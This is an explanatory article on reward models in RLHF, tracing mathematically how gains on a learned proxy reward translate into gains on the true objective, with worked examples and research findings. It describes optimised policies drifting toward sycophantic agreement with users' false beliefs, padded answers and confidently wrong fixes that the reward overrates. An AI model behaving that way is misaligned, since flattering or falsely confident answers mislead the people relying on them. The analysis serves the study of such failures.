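# How Gains on a Learned Reward Carry Over to the True Objective

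## Reward models, best-of-n and the two gains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people like its answers better. Here, a language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers. Next, they collect human judgements of the model's own answers, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score well under the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use judgements in addition to examples because it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or harmlessness seldom have a single correct answer to copy.

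The reward model's score only approximates what the developers want. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, calls this score the proxy reward, r, and uses golden reward, r*, for the quantity one wants to raise. The golden reward might be careful human judgement or the correctness of an answer. It is usually expensive to measure, which is why developers optimise the proxy instead. The worry about optimising a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Working out how much of a gain in r is also a gain in r* takes some mathematics.

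### Fitting scores to comparisons

Reward models are trained on pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. For training, the record includes only the prompt, the two answers and this preference, without a score or a reason.

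The usual way to get from such records to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The formula then predicts that people choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. If the scores were 4 and 1, the prediction would be 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln(probability of the choice that the annotator made). With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty for a single choice is 0.31 if the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.31 if they chose the Zuma answer. Developers often build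 the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also have predicted 73%. The formula depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, so no number of comparisons can determine the level of the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal policy (derived below). A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and it can't be compared with a 2 on another prompt. Researchers set the level by convention. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift every reward model so that the starting policy's average score is zero. Insofar as the Bradley-Terry formula describes how people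 choose, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the log-odds that a person prefers the higher-scored one.

### Two ways to optimise the score

Best-of-n is the simpler method. It draws n responses from the original language model, called the reference policy, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's parameters don't change, but every answer requires generating n responses.

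The rest of this section uses an invented example in which someone asks a model why a program crashes, and the model has only three possible responses.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward r | Golden reward r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reply | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct fix | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, confident, wrong fix | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Best-of-4 returns the vague reply only if all four draws are vague, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. It returns the long reply if at least one draw is long, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. It returns the correct fix with the remaining probability, 0.53. The correct fix is therefore more common than in a single draw, but the long reply, which is confident and wrong, is more than three times as common.

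Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, raising the probability of responses that score well. Without a restraint, it would push all the probability onto whatever scores highest, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to the answers people compared, and that the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

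The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p for the reference policy and q for the optimised one. Then

KL(q‖p) = the sum, over responses y, of q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If p gives two responses 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), about 0.37 nats. If q always gives the same one of the two responses, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero only when the policies are identical, and it is infinite if q ever produces a response that p never would. It is not symmetric, and swapping p and q in the 90/10 example gives 0.51 nats. It also does not measure improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without improving either reward.

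Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise E_q[r] − λ·KL(q‖p), where E_q[r] is the average proxy reward when responses come from q, and λ is the strength of the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, Liu and colleagues write τ, and Mroueh's β is 1/λ.) The ideal solution has a simple form. Define

q_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under p, and is there only to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives r = λ·ln(q_λ/p) + λ·ln Z. Put that into the objective, and it becomes

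λ·ln Z − λ·KL(q‖q_λ).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q_λ, so q_λ is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that this result follows from the non-negativity of KL divergence alone. He also traces the same exponential form through statistical physics and control theory, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

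In the crashing-program case with λ = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, then rescales the results to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A smaller λ allows more optimisation. Halving it squares the multipliers and raises the probability of the long wrong reply from 0.34 to 0.66.

Actual training can fall well short of this ideal. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) computed the best attainable trade-off between reward and KL divergence on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to prompts that invite harmful ones. Best-of-n lay on or near that limit for every n they tried, up to 10,000. Two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed substantially below it, even after a search over settings. They scored the results with the same reward they had optimised, so the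 comparison covers the proxy reward and doesn't show how the methods compare on the golden reward.

### The gap identity

The proxy gain is the rise in average proxy reward from the reference policy to the optimised one, E_q[r] − E_p[r]. The golden gain is the corresponding rise in average golden reward, E_q[r*] − E_p[r*]. Both are differences, so any arbitrary constant added to either reward cancels out.

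Let the error on a response be r − r*, positive where the reward model overrates. For every response, r* equals r minus the error. Averages respect subtraction, so this is also true of the average under q and of the average under p. Subtracting one from the other gives

golden gain = proxy gain − (E_q[r − r*] − E_p[r − r*]).

The bracketed term is the proxy-golden gap, which is how much the average error grows from the reference policy to the optimised one. Gao and colleagues describe the gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. The derivation doesn't depend on how q was obtained, so the identity holds for best-of-n and for both good and bad training.

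For best-of-4 on the crashing program, the average proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 1.214, a gain of 0.714. The proxy's only error is scoring the long wrong reply 2 points too high. This error averages 0.2 under the reference policy and 0.688 under best-of-4, an increase of 0.488. Subtracting that increase from the proxy gain leaves a golden gain of about 0.23, which matches the rise in the probability of the correct fix from 0.30 to 0.53.

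Adding 5 to all three proxy scores makes the reward model badly wrong about every response, but it doesn't change the golden gain. The average error now goes from 5.2 to 5.688, which is still an increase of 0.488, because the added 5 cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt but not among the responses to one prompt also cancel, because both policies answer the same prompts. Errors that do vary among responses make the golden gain smaller than the proxy gain only if optimisation shifts probability towards overrated responses. If it shifts probability towards underrated ones, the golden gain is larger than the proxy gain.

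A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues makes this precise for the ideal KL-penalised policy. Optimisation multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ)/Z, and they show that the gain in any reward, including one that nobody optimised, equals the covariance between that reward and this multiplier under the reference policy. The gap between the gains in r and r* is therefore the covariance between the error, r − r*, and the multiplier. It depends on whether the error is high where the multiplier is high, so the average size of the error on ordinary responses is not enough to determine it. With λ = 1, the long wrong reply has a multiplier of 3.43, and the covariance is 0.1 × 2 × 3.43 − 0.2, or 0.49.

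The same lesson seems to hold, with a qualification, for real training, which proceeds by small steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that follows the exact gradient of the proxy reward on a single prompt. Errors on responses that score below the starting average generally do little harm, because those responses do not gain probability. The exception is when one of them was the best response available. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect, but the guarantee for these requires their starting probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An error on a rare response may therefore be harmless in a short run and matter in a long one, much as the long wrong reply goes from 10% to 66% when λ is small enough.

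The identity holds by definition and cannot be used to predict anything without information about r*. It also assumes that r and r* use the same units. If r were exactly twice r*, the proxy gain would be double the golden gain and the "error" would grow steadily, yet best-of-n would pick the same responses with either reward. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from a difference in scale. Gao and colleagues rescale their proxy scores against held-out comparisons for roughly this reason.

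Monteiro Paes and colleagues study a different shortfall that goes by similar names, the golden reward lost by optimising r instead of r* itself. In the crashing-program case with λ = 1, optimising the golden reward directly would have given a golden gain of 0.24, and optimising the proxy gives 0.08, so the loss between the two policies is 0.16. The proxy-golden gap in the same case is 0.49, because it compares the two rewards on the policy optimised for the proxy. A developer deciding how far to discount a reported improvement needs the proxy-golden gap.

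### Smaller, level, or falling

People who say that a reward model "breaks" under optimisation may mean any of three things. The golden gain can be smaller than the proxy gain but still growing. It can level off while the proxy gain continues to climb. Or it can start to fall, so that further optimisation makes the answers worse. Strictly, only the third case is over-optimisation.

All three can come from the same reward model and the same policy. In the crashing program example, the proxy scores can stay fixed while the true value of the long reply varies. The reply could be worth 1.5 if it contains the correct fix and a useful explanation, 1 if it contains the correct fix and a lot of padding, or 0 if it is wrong, as before. The ideal KL-penalised policy is the same in all three cases because it depends only on r.

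| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | Golden gain, long reply worth 1.5 | Golden gain, long reply worth 1 | Golden gain, long reply worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 2.02 | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 0.125 | 2.29 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

By the identity, the golden gain keeps growing as long as the average error grows more slowly than the average proxy reward, levels off when the two grow at the same rate, and falls when the error grows faster. A developer whose golden gain is still growing, but is smaller than the proxy gain, has forecast too large an improvement but should continue optimizing. Once the golden gain levels off, further optimization moves the policy further from the reference policy without improving the answers. Stopping earlier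 gives better answers only if the golden gain has started to fall.

You can't distinguish these cases from a single measurement, because at λ = 1 the golden gain is below the proxy gain in every column. The columns separate only as λ shrinks. The golden gain can also turn down while the result is still better than the start. Best-of-10 on the original crashing program has a golden gain of 0.04, down from 0.23 for best-of-4.

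Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the golden reward plus independent random noise. If the golden reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or confined to a narrow range, the golden reward comes out smaller than predicted but always rises with the proxy. In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judges, the golden reward rose and then fell, so noise of this kind cannot fully explain the result. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert also distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse at the same task on fresh data, whereas an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on fresh prompts.

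## Where the error in a learned reward comes from

In the crashing-program example, the reward model scores the long, confident, wrong fix at 2, although its golden reward is 0. At least five things could cause such an error. They often occur together, but more data helps with only some of them.

| Source of error | How the wrong fix could come to score 2 | Would more comparisons of the same kind remove it? |
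|---|---|---|
| Labels differ from what people want on reflection | Annotators chose it because it looked thorough, and did not run the code | No |
| Annotators disagree at random | The few annotators who saw similar answers happened to like them | Yes |
| Too little data | Hardly any comparisons turned on whether a fix worked | Yes |
| The reward model relies on easy features | Long, confident answers were usually the better ones in the training data | Only partly |
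| The response is unlike the training data | No annotator ever compared a fix like this one | No, unless the new comparisons include such responses |

### Labels that differ from what people want

A label records what one person picked at the time, but the golden reward may be what that person would pick after checking the facts or trying out the code. Some datasets are even further removed from the golden reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets. One uses upvotes on StackExchange answers as its labels. Another has no human labels, because its makers generated the "worse" answers by instructing a language model to be unhelpful.

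*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that labels can differ from more careful judgements. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used technical jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite other answers to create pairs that differed mainly in jargon, and asked people to choose between them and justify the choice in writing. Jargon counted for less in these judgements, but list formatting counted for more, so closer comparison doesn't simply remove people's preferences about style. The two sets of annotators judged different answers, so this is only a rough measure of how labels differ from careful judgements.

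### Agreement with the user's stated views

Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) is the label error with the most complete theory. The best-known case in a deployed assistant is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimising a reward makes sycophancy more common. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A response can either agree with the user or correct them.

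Their result starts from the covariance formula in the previous section, with its multiplier exp(r/λ)/Z. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under weak optimisation λ is large, and exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ. To a first approximation, then,

change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(g, r) / λ,

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. If this covariance is positive on average over prompts, there is some range of weak optimisation in which agreement becomes more common. The same theorem holds for any other behaviour one might put in place of g.

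For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals

P · (1 − P) · (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses),

where P is the reference policy's probability of agreeing. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the muscle claim 20% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.5 higher on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. At λ = 5, the probability of agreeing rises from 20% to about 21.6%. If the reference policy almost never agreed, P would be close to zero and weak optimisation would have little to amplify.

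Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect on agreement, because the highest scores then matter more than the averages. In Shapira and colleagues' example, every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so under weak optimisation (λ = 10) it becomes slightly more common. Under stronger optimisation (λ = 1), the few corrections that score 5 outweigh this difference, and agreement becomes rarer. A few highly overrated agreeing responses could instead make agreement more common.

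With unlimited data and annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two responses' learned scores is the log-odds that annotators choose one over the other. The difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses therefore equals the average log-odds that annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create this difference, because comparing two agreeing responses gives no information about whether agreement is better than correction.

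The average log-odds can be negative even when annotators usually choose agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction. If choices depart somewhat from the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward still favours agreement when the average log-odds is large enough to outweigh the misfit. If the true and fitted choice probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the fitted ones are off by 0.02 on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is sufficient.

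Since the derivation already assumes unlimited data, collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would not help. The reward model would only learn their preference for agreement more exactly. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this preference. A response that agrees may feel more supportive, even to an annotator who doesn't share the user's belief, or the annotator may hold the same misconception as the user. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, but Shapira and colleagues do not test this conjecture.

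One study tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. Its prompts come from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's mistaken hint, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to agree and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then scored them all with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n with a separate language model made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the prompts where corrections had the higher average.

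So the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The theorem concerns the average over prompts, so whether agreement grows overall depends on the size of the tilt on each prompt as well as the 30–40% share. In one comparison, a model did agree more often after PPO training than before it. Some of the measured tilt may also reflect style, because the instruction to agree probably changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and the study did not control for length or sentiment.

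Newer reward models still make this error. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench2, a widely used benchmark. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. This made the best of the five favour the wrong answer in 23.7% of cases, and the worst, an older model built on DeBERTa, in 63.3%. Bharadwaj and colleagues got a milder result with flattering rewrites of answers to opinionated questions. Their reward models favoured the flattering version somewhat less often than people did, though they still conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. The two results are compatible because praising someone's question is a different behaviour from endorsing their factual mistake.

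Experiments with a gold reward model cannot show the effect of mistaken human labels. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of people, both to label the data that trains the proxy and to judge the optimised policy. The labels therefore reflect the golden reward by design. Any gap between the proxy and golden rewards in these experiments comes from other sources of error, and mistaken human labels could widen it in practice.

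### Random disagreement and too little data

The Bradley-Terry formula uses disagreement among annotators to estimate how far apart two scores should be, so disagreement is not a problem in itself. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer, the estimated difference is about 1. For n independent choices with probability p, the standard error of that estimate is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), which is 0.23 here. With 10,000 annotators it would be 0.02. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair so often, but a reward model can pool similar pairs, and random disagreement averages out similarly.

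Lasting differences in taste between annotators do not cancel out as more data is collected. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a detailed answer over a brief one 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose it only 5% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 59% of comparisons overall, so the learned difference in reward between the two answers approaches 0.36 as data accumulates. Each group's own difference is about 2.9, in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues list such variation among annotators as one of the main statistical problems in RLHF. Whether 0.36 counts as an error depends on whose judgement the golden reward represents.

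Ordinary test results make it hard to tell how much of a reward model's error comes from human disagreement. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, and another on RLCD, the dataset with the deliberately unhelpful answers. The first matched held-out labels 61.5% of the time, and the second 80%. Human disagreement probably accounts for part of the difference, but these figures also reflect the reward models' own mistakes. Even the majority vote of three people that Bharadwaj and colleagues use as their standard is somewhat noisy, by their own account.

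With too few comparisons, a reward model's weights are imprecise, as a simplified model shows. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and response. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the size that Singhal and colleagues used, has 4,096 such features, and WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons, or fewer than five per weight. Real training adjusts more than these weights, so this only gives a sense of scale. A comparison helps estimate a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. If few pairs differ in whether the code runs, the weight on working code will be imprecise. More comparisons fix this, and experiments with gold reward models have measured how much they improve the gain on the gold reward.

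### Easy features: length and confidence

More data of the same kind won't help a reward model tell two features apart if they always occur together. Suppose completeness rises exactly in step with length in the training data. A reward model that uses only completeness, one that uses only length, and one that weights both equally would predict every label equally well, but they would score a padded answer with no content very differently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, however many there are. In real data, length and completeness are only correlated, so a large enough dataset could in principle separate them. Even so, reward models have tended to rely on length much more than the labels seem to justify.

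In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied in 2023, annotators or their substitutes had chosen the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. Yet the correlation between the learned reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD. PPO training on the WebGPT reward raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers then grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. Only 2% of the WebGPT gain came from within the groups, compared with 27% for RLCD and 53% for StackExchange, where answers were already near the length limit before training. A KL penalty three times as strong reduced the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, but 85% of the smaller gain still came from length.

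They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the full reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may also be biased towards length, but that can't be the whole explanation, because taking the longest of eight samples gave longer WebGPT answers than training on the length formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Training for length under a KL penalty seems to have improved the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

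Balancing the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length lowered the correlation with length to −0.13 for WebGPT. Accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. This suggests that the reward model had learned little from WebGPT besides length. On RLCD, balancing left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.62.

In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, where guessing would conflict on about half. The rate varied by feature, from 12.6% for list formatting to over 50% for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36).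 *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type to the list of suspect features.

Developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and in some settings they have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution to a grade-school maths problem above an incorrect one. They tested correct solutions of ordinary length, about 170 words, and then versions padded to about 480 words.

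| Reward model | Correct solution of ordinary length | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones here, but it rewards padding. The four newer models do distinguish them, but they penalise padding enough to rank a wrong answer first more often. Even so, the scores of one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, rise with length across the varied responses in RewardBench2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. For the proxy-golden gap, only the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt matters. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the absolute value of that correlation averaged only 0.10 over the five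 models.

Reward models' preference for a confident tone remains a bigger problem. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the share that reward models scored above unhedged wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedging a wrong answer ought to raise its score, but on maths questions the four newer models scored the hedged version above the unhedged one less than 6% of the time. Optimising such a reward can therefore train a policy to sound sure whether or not it is right.

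Training on different kinds of comparisons can reduce these errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected answers from the Skywork data, rewrote them to be, for example, vaguer or heavier in jargon, and kept them labelled as rejected. Training on these extra pairs lowered the overall rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. The rate for length fell by only 3.4 points, and the rates for flattery and list formatting rose slightly.

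### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, and optimisation changes what the policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues show how this change can make an error harmful. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Without the length penalty, the model's stated confidence and accuracy did not change. With the penalty, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

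This same reward model had marked down hedged correct answers by 27 points in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Its bias towards confident answers therefore already existed, but seems to have done little harm until the penalty pushed the policy towards short answers. Part of the accuracy loss may have occurred simply because short answers leave less room for reasoning. The experiment doesn't directly measure the reward model's error on unfamiliar text, but it does show that checking a reward model on one set of responses may miss problems that appear on another.

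Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction of a single bias, such as length, from one that shifts the problem to another feature. This holds even if the score uses the golden reward of every response in the set, because two reward models can agree on the whole set and still differ on the responses that the optimised policy later produces.

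Collecting ten times as many comparisons of ordinary answers would leave this problem largely in place, because annotators would still not see the answers the optimised policy gives. Having them compare those answers would address the problem directly, but they would need to do so repeatedly, because training on the corrected reward changes the policy again.

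## Worked calculations: how choosing the highest score selects for error

Many errors in a learned reward are systematic. For instance, a reward model that favours confident answers consistently overrates them. But choosing the highest score leads to overestimates even when the scores have no systematic error.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who believes it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

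If the estimates are unbiased, the highest one is on average at least the true value of the chosen option, even when the errors aren't normal and the options aren't equally good. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the truly best option. Because that estimate is unbiased, its average is the best option's true value, which is at least the true value of whichever option is chosen. The average highest estimate equals the average true value of the chosen option only if the best option always gets the highest estimate.

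The curse weakens as the options move apart in true value, because errors then change the choice less often. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that if the three true values are 1 standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At 2 standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Because of a simulation error, they had originally reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse weakens much more slowly than they first thought. The curse also grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good options instead of three, the expected disappointment is about 2 standard deviations.

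Economists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) also describes it as an instance of regression to the mean.

### Best-of-16 with normal noise

In best-of-n, the options are responses and the estimates are proxy rewards. The golden reward also varies across responses, so choosing the highest proxy reward favors real quality as well as error. A simple model shows how much of each.

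Suppose the golden reward r* of responses to a prompt is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the proxy reward be r = r* + noise, where the noise is independent of r* and has the same distribution. The variances add, so r has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 independent standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the response that best-of-16 keeps has an average proxy reward of about 1.41 × 1.77, or 2.50. This is also the proxy gain, since the average proxy reward under the reference policy is 0.

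The score is the sum of two independent quantities with the same distribution, so by symmetry each contributes half of it on average. The golden gain is therefore 1.25, and the other 1.25 is the proxy-golden gap.

For unequal variances, let b = Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(noise)) and consider the quantity r* − b·r. Its covariance with r is Var(r*) − b·Var(r), which is zero. When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance means that they are independent, so r* − b·r averages 0 at every value of r. The average golden reward of responses with score r is therefore b·r. Best-of-n uses nothing but r to choose, so

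golden gain = Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(noise)) × proxy gain.

In this model, the ratio is also the square of the correlation between r and r*. A noisier reward model produces a larger proxy gain and a smaller golden gain. With a noise variance of 3, best-of-16 has a proxy gain of 3.53 and a golden gain of 0.88. With a noise variance of 0.25, the gains are 1.97 and 1.58. A developer who chose the reward model with the larger proxy gain would choose the worse one.

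The ratio does not depend on n. The next table uses a noise variance of 1 again and includes the golden gain from selecting on r* itself for comparison.

| n | Proxy gain | Golden gain | Golden gain if r* were the selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The golden gain is always half the proxy gain, so it never levels off or falls. Noise reduces the golden gain by less than the difference between the two gains. At n = 16, the proxy gain overstates the golden gain by 1.25, but a perfect reward model would have added only 0.52 to the golden gain.

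Scores become less informative near the top. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal noise, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the highest-scoring options tends to zero, but extremely slowly. In this example, the correlation is 0.71 over all responses, 0.38 among the top-scoring 10% and 0.30 among the top 1%. It stays positive, so choosing a higher score still helps on average. Results can be much worse when errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common.

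### A rare response with a large error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which optimisation ends up making the answers worse. The golden reward is the probability that a response is acceptable. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the golden reward plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which the preference data rewards but which has nothing to do with acceptability.

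| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Golden reward r* | Spurious feature | Proxy reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the good response above the fair one, and those two make up 98% of what the policy produces. Its mistake is to give the rare response, which is the worst of the three, the highest score, 0.02 above the good one. Applying the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy, with probabilities proportional to p·exp(r/λ), gives these results:

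| λ | Probability of good | Probability of rare | Average proxy reward | Average golden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first, optimisation mainly moves probability from the fair response to the good one, because the difference between their scores is large. By λ = 0.035, the fair response has nearly disappeared and the golden reward is close to its peak. After that, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to replace good responses with rare ones. Each replacement raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers the golden reward by 0.5. Once λ is below about 0.0083, the policy is worse than the initial policy, and as λ approaches zero, the golden reward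 approaches 0.4.

The early results show no sign of this. At λ = 0.035 the proxy gain is 0.067 and the golden gain is 0.119, so a developer who measured both would conclude that the reward model underestimates the improvement. It does, because the good and fair responses differ by 0.3 in golden reward but only 0.14 in proxy reward.

Under the KL penalty, the rare response's low starting probability gives little protection. The odds of the rare response against the good one are (0.02/0.49) · exp(0.02/λ), which are even at λ = 0.00625. If the rare response were 100 times rarer, the odds would be even at λ = 0.0026, less than a threefold change in the penalty. Best-of-n, by contrast, can't select a response until it has drawn it, so a response 100 times rarer takes roughly 100 times as many draws to find. With the original probabilities, best-of-n has its highest golden reward, 0.844, at n =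 4. At n = 16 the golden reward is 0.762, and from n = 19 onwards it is below that of a single draw.

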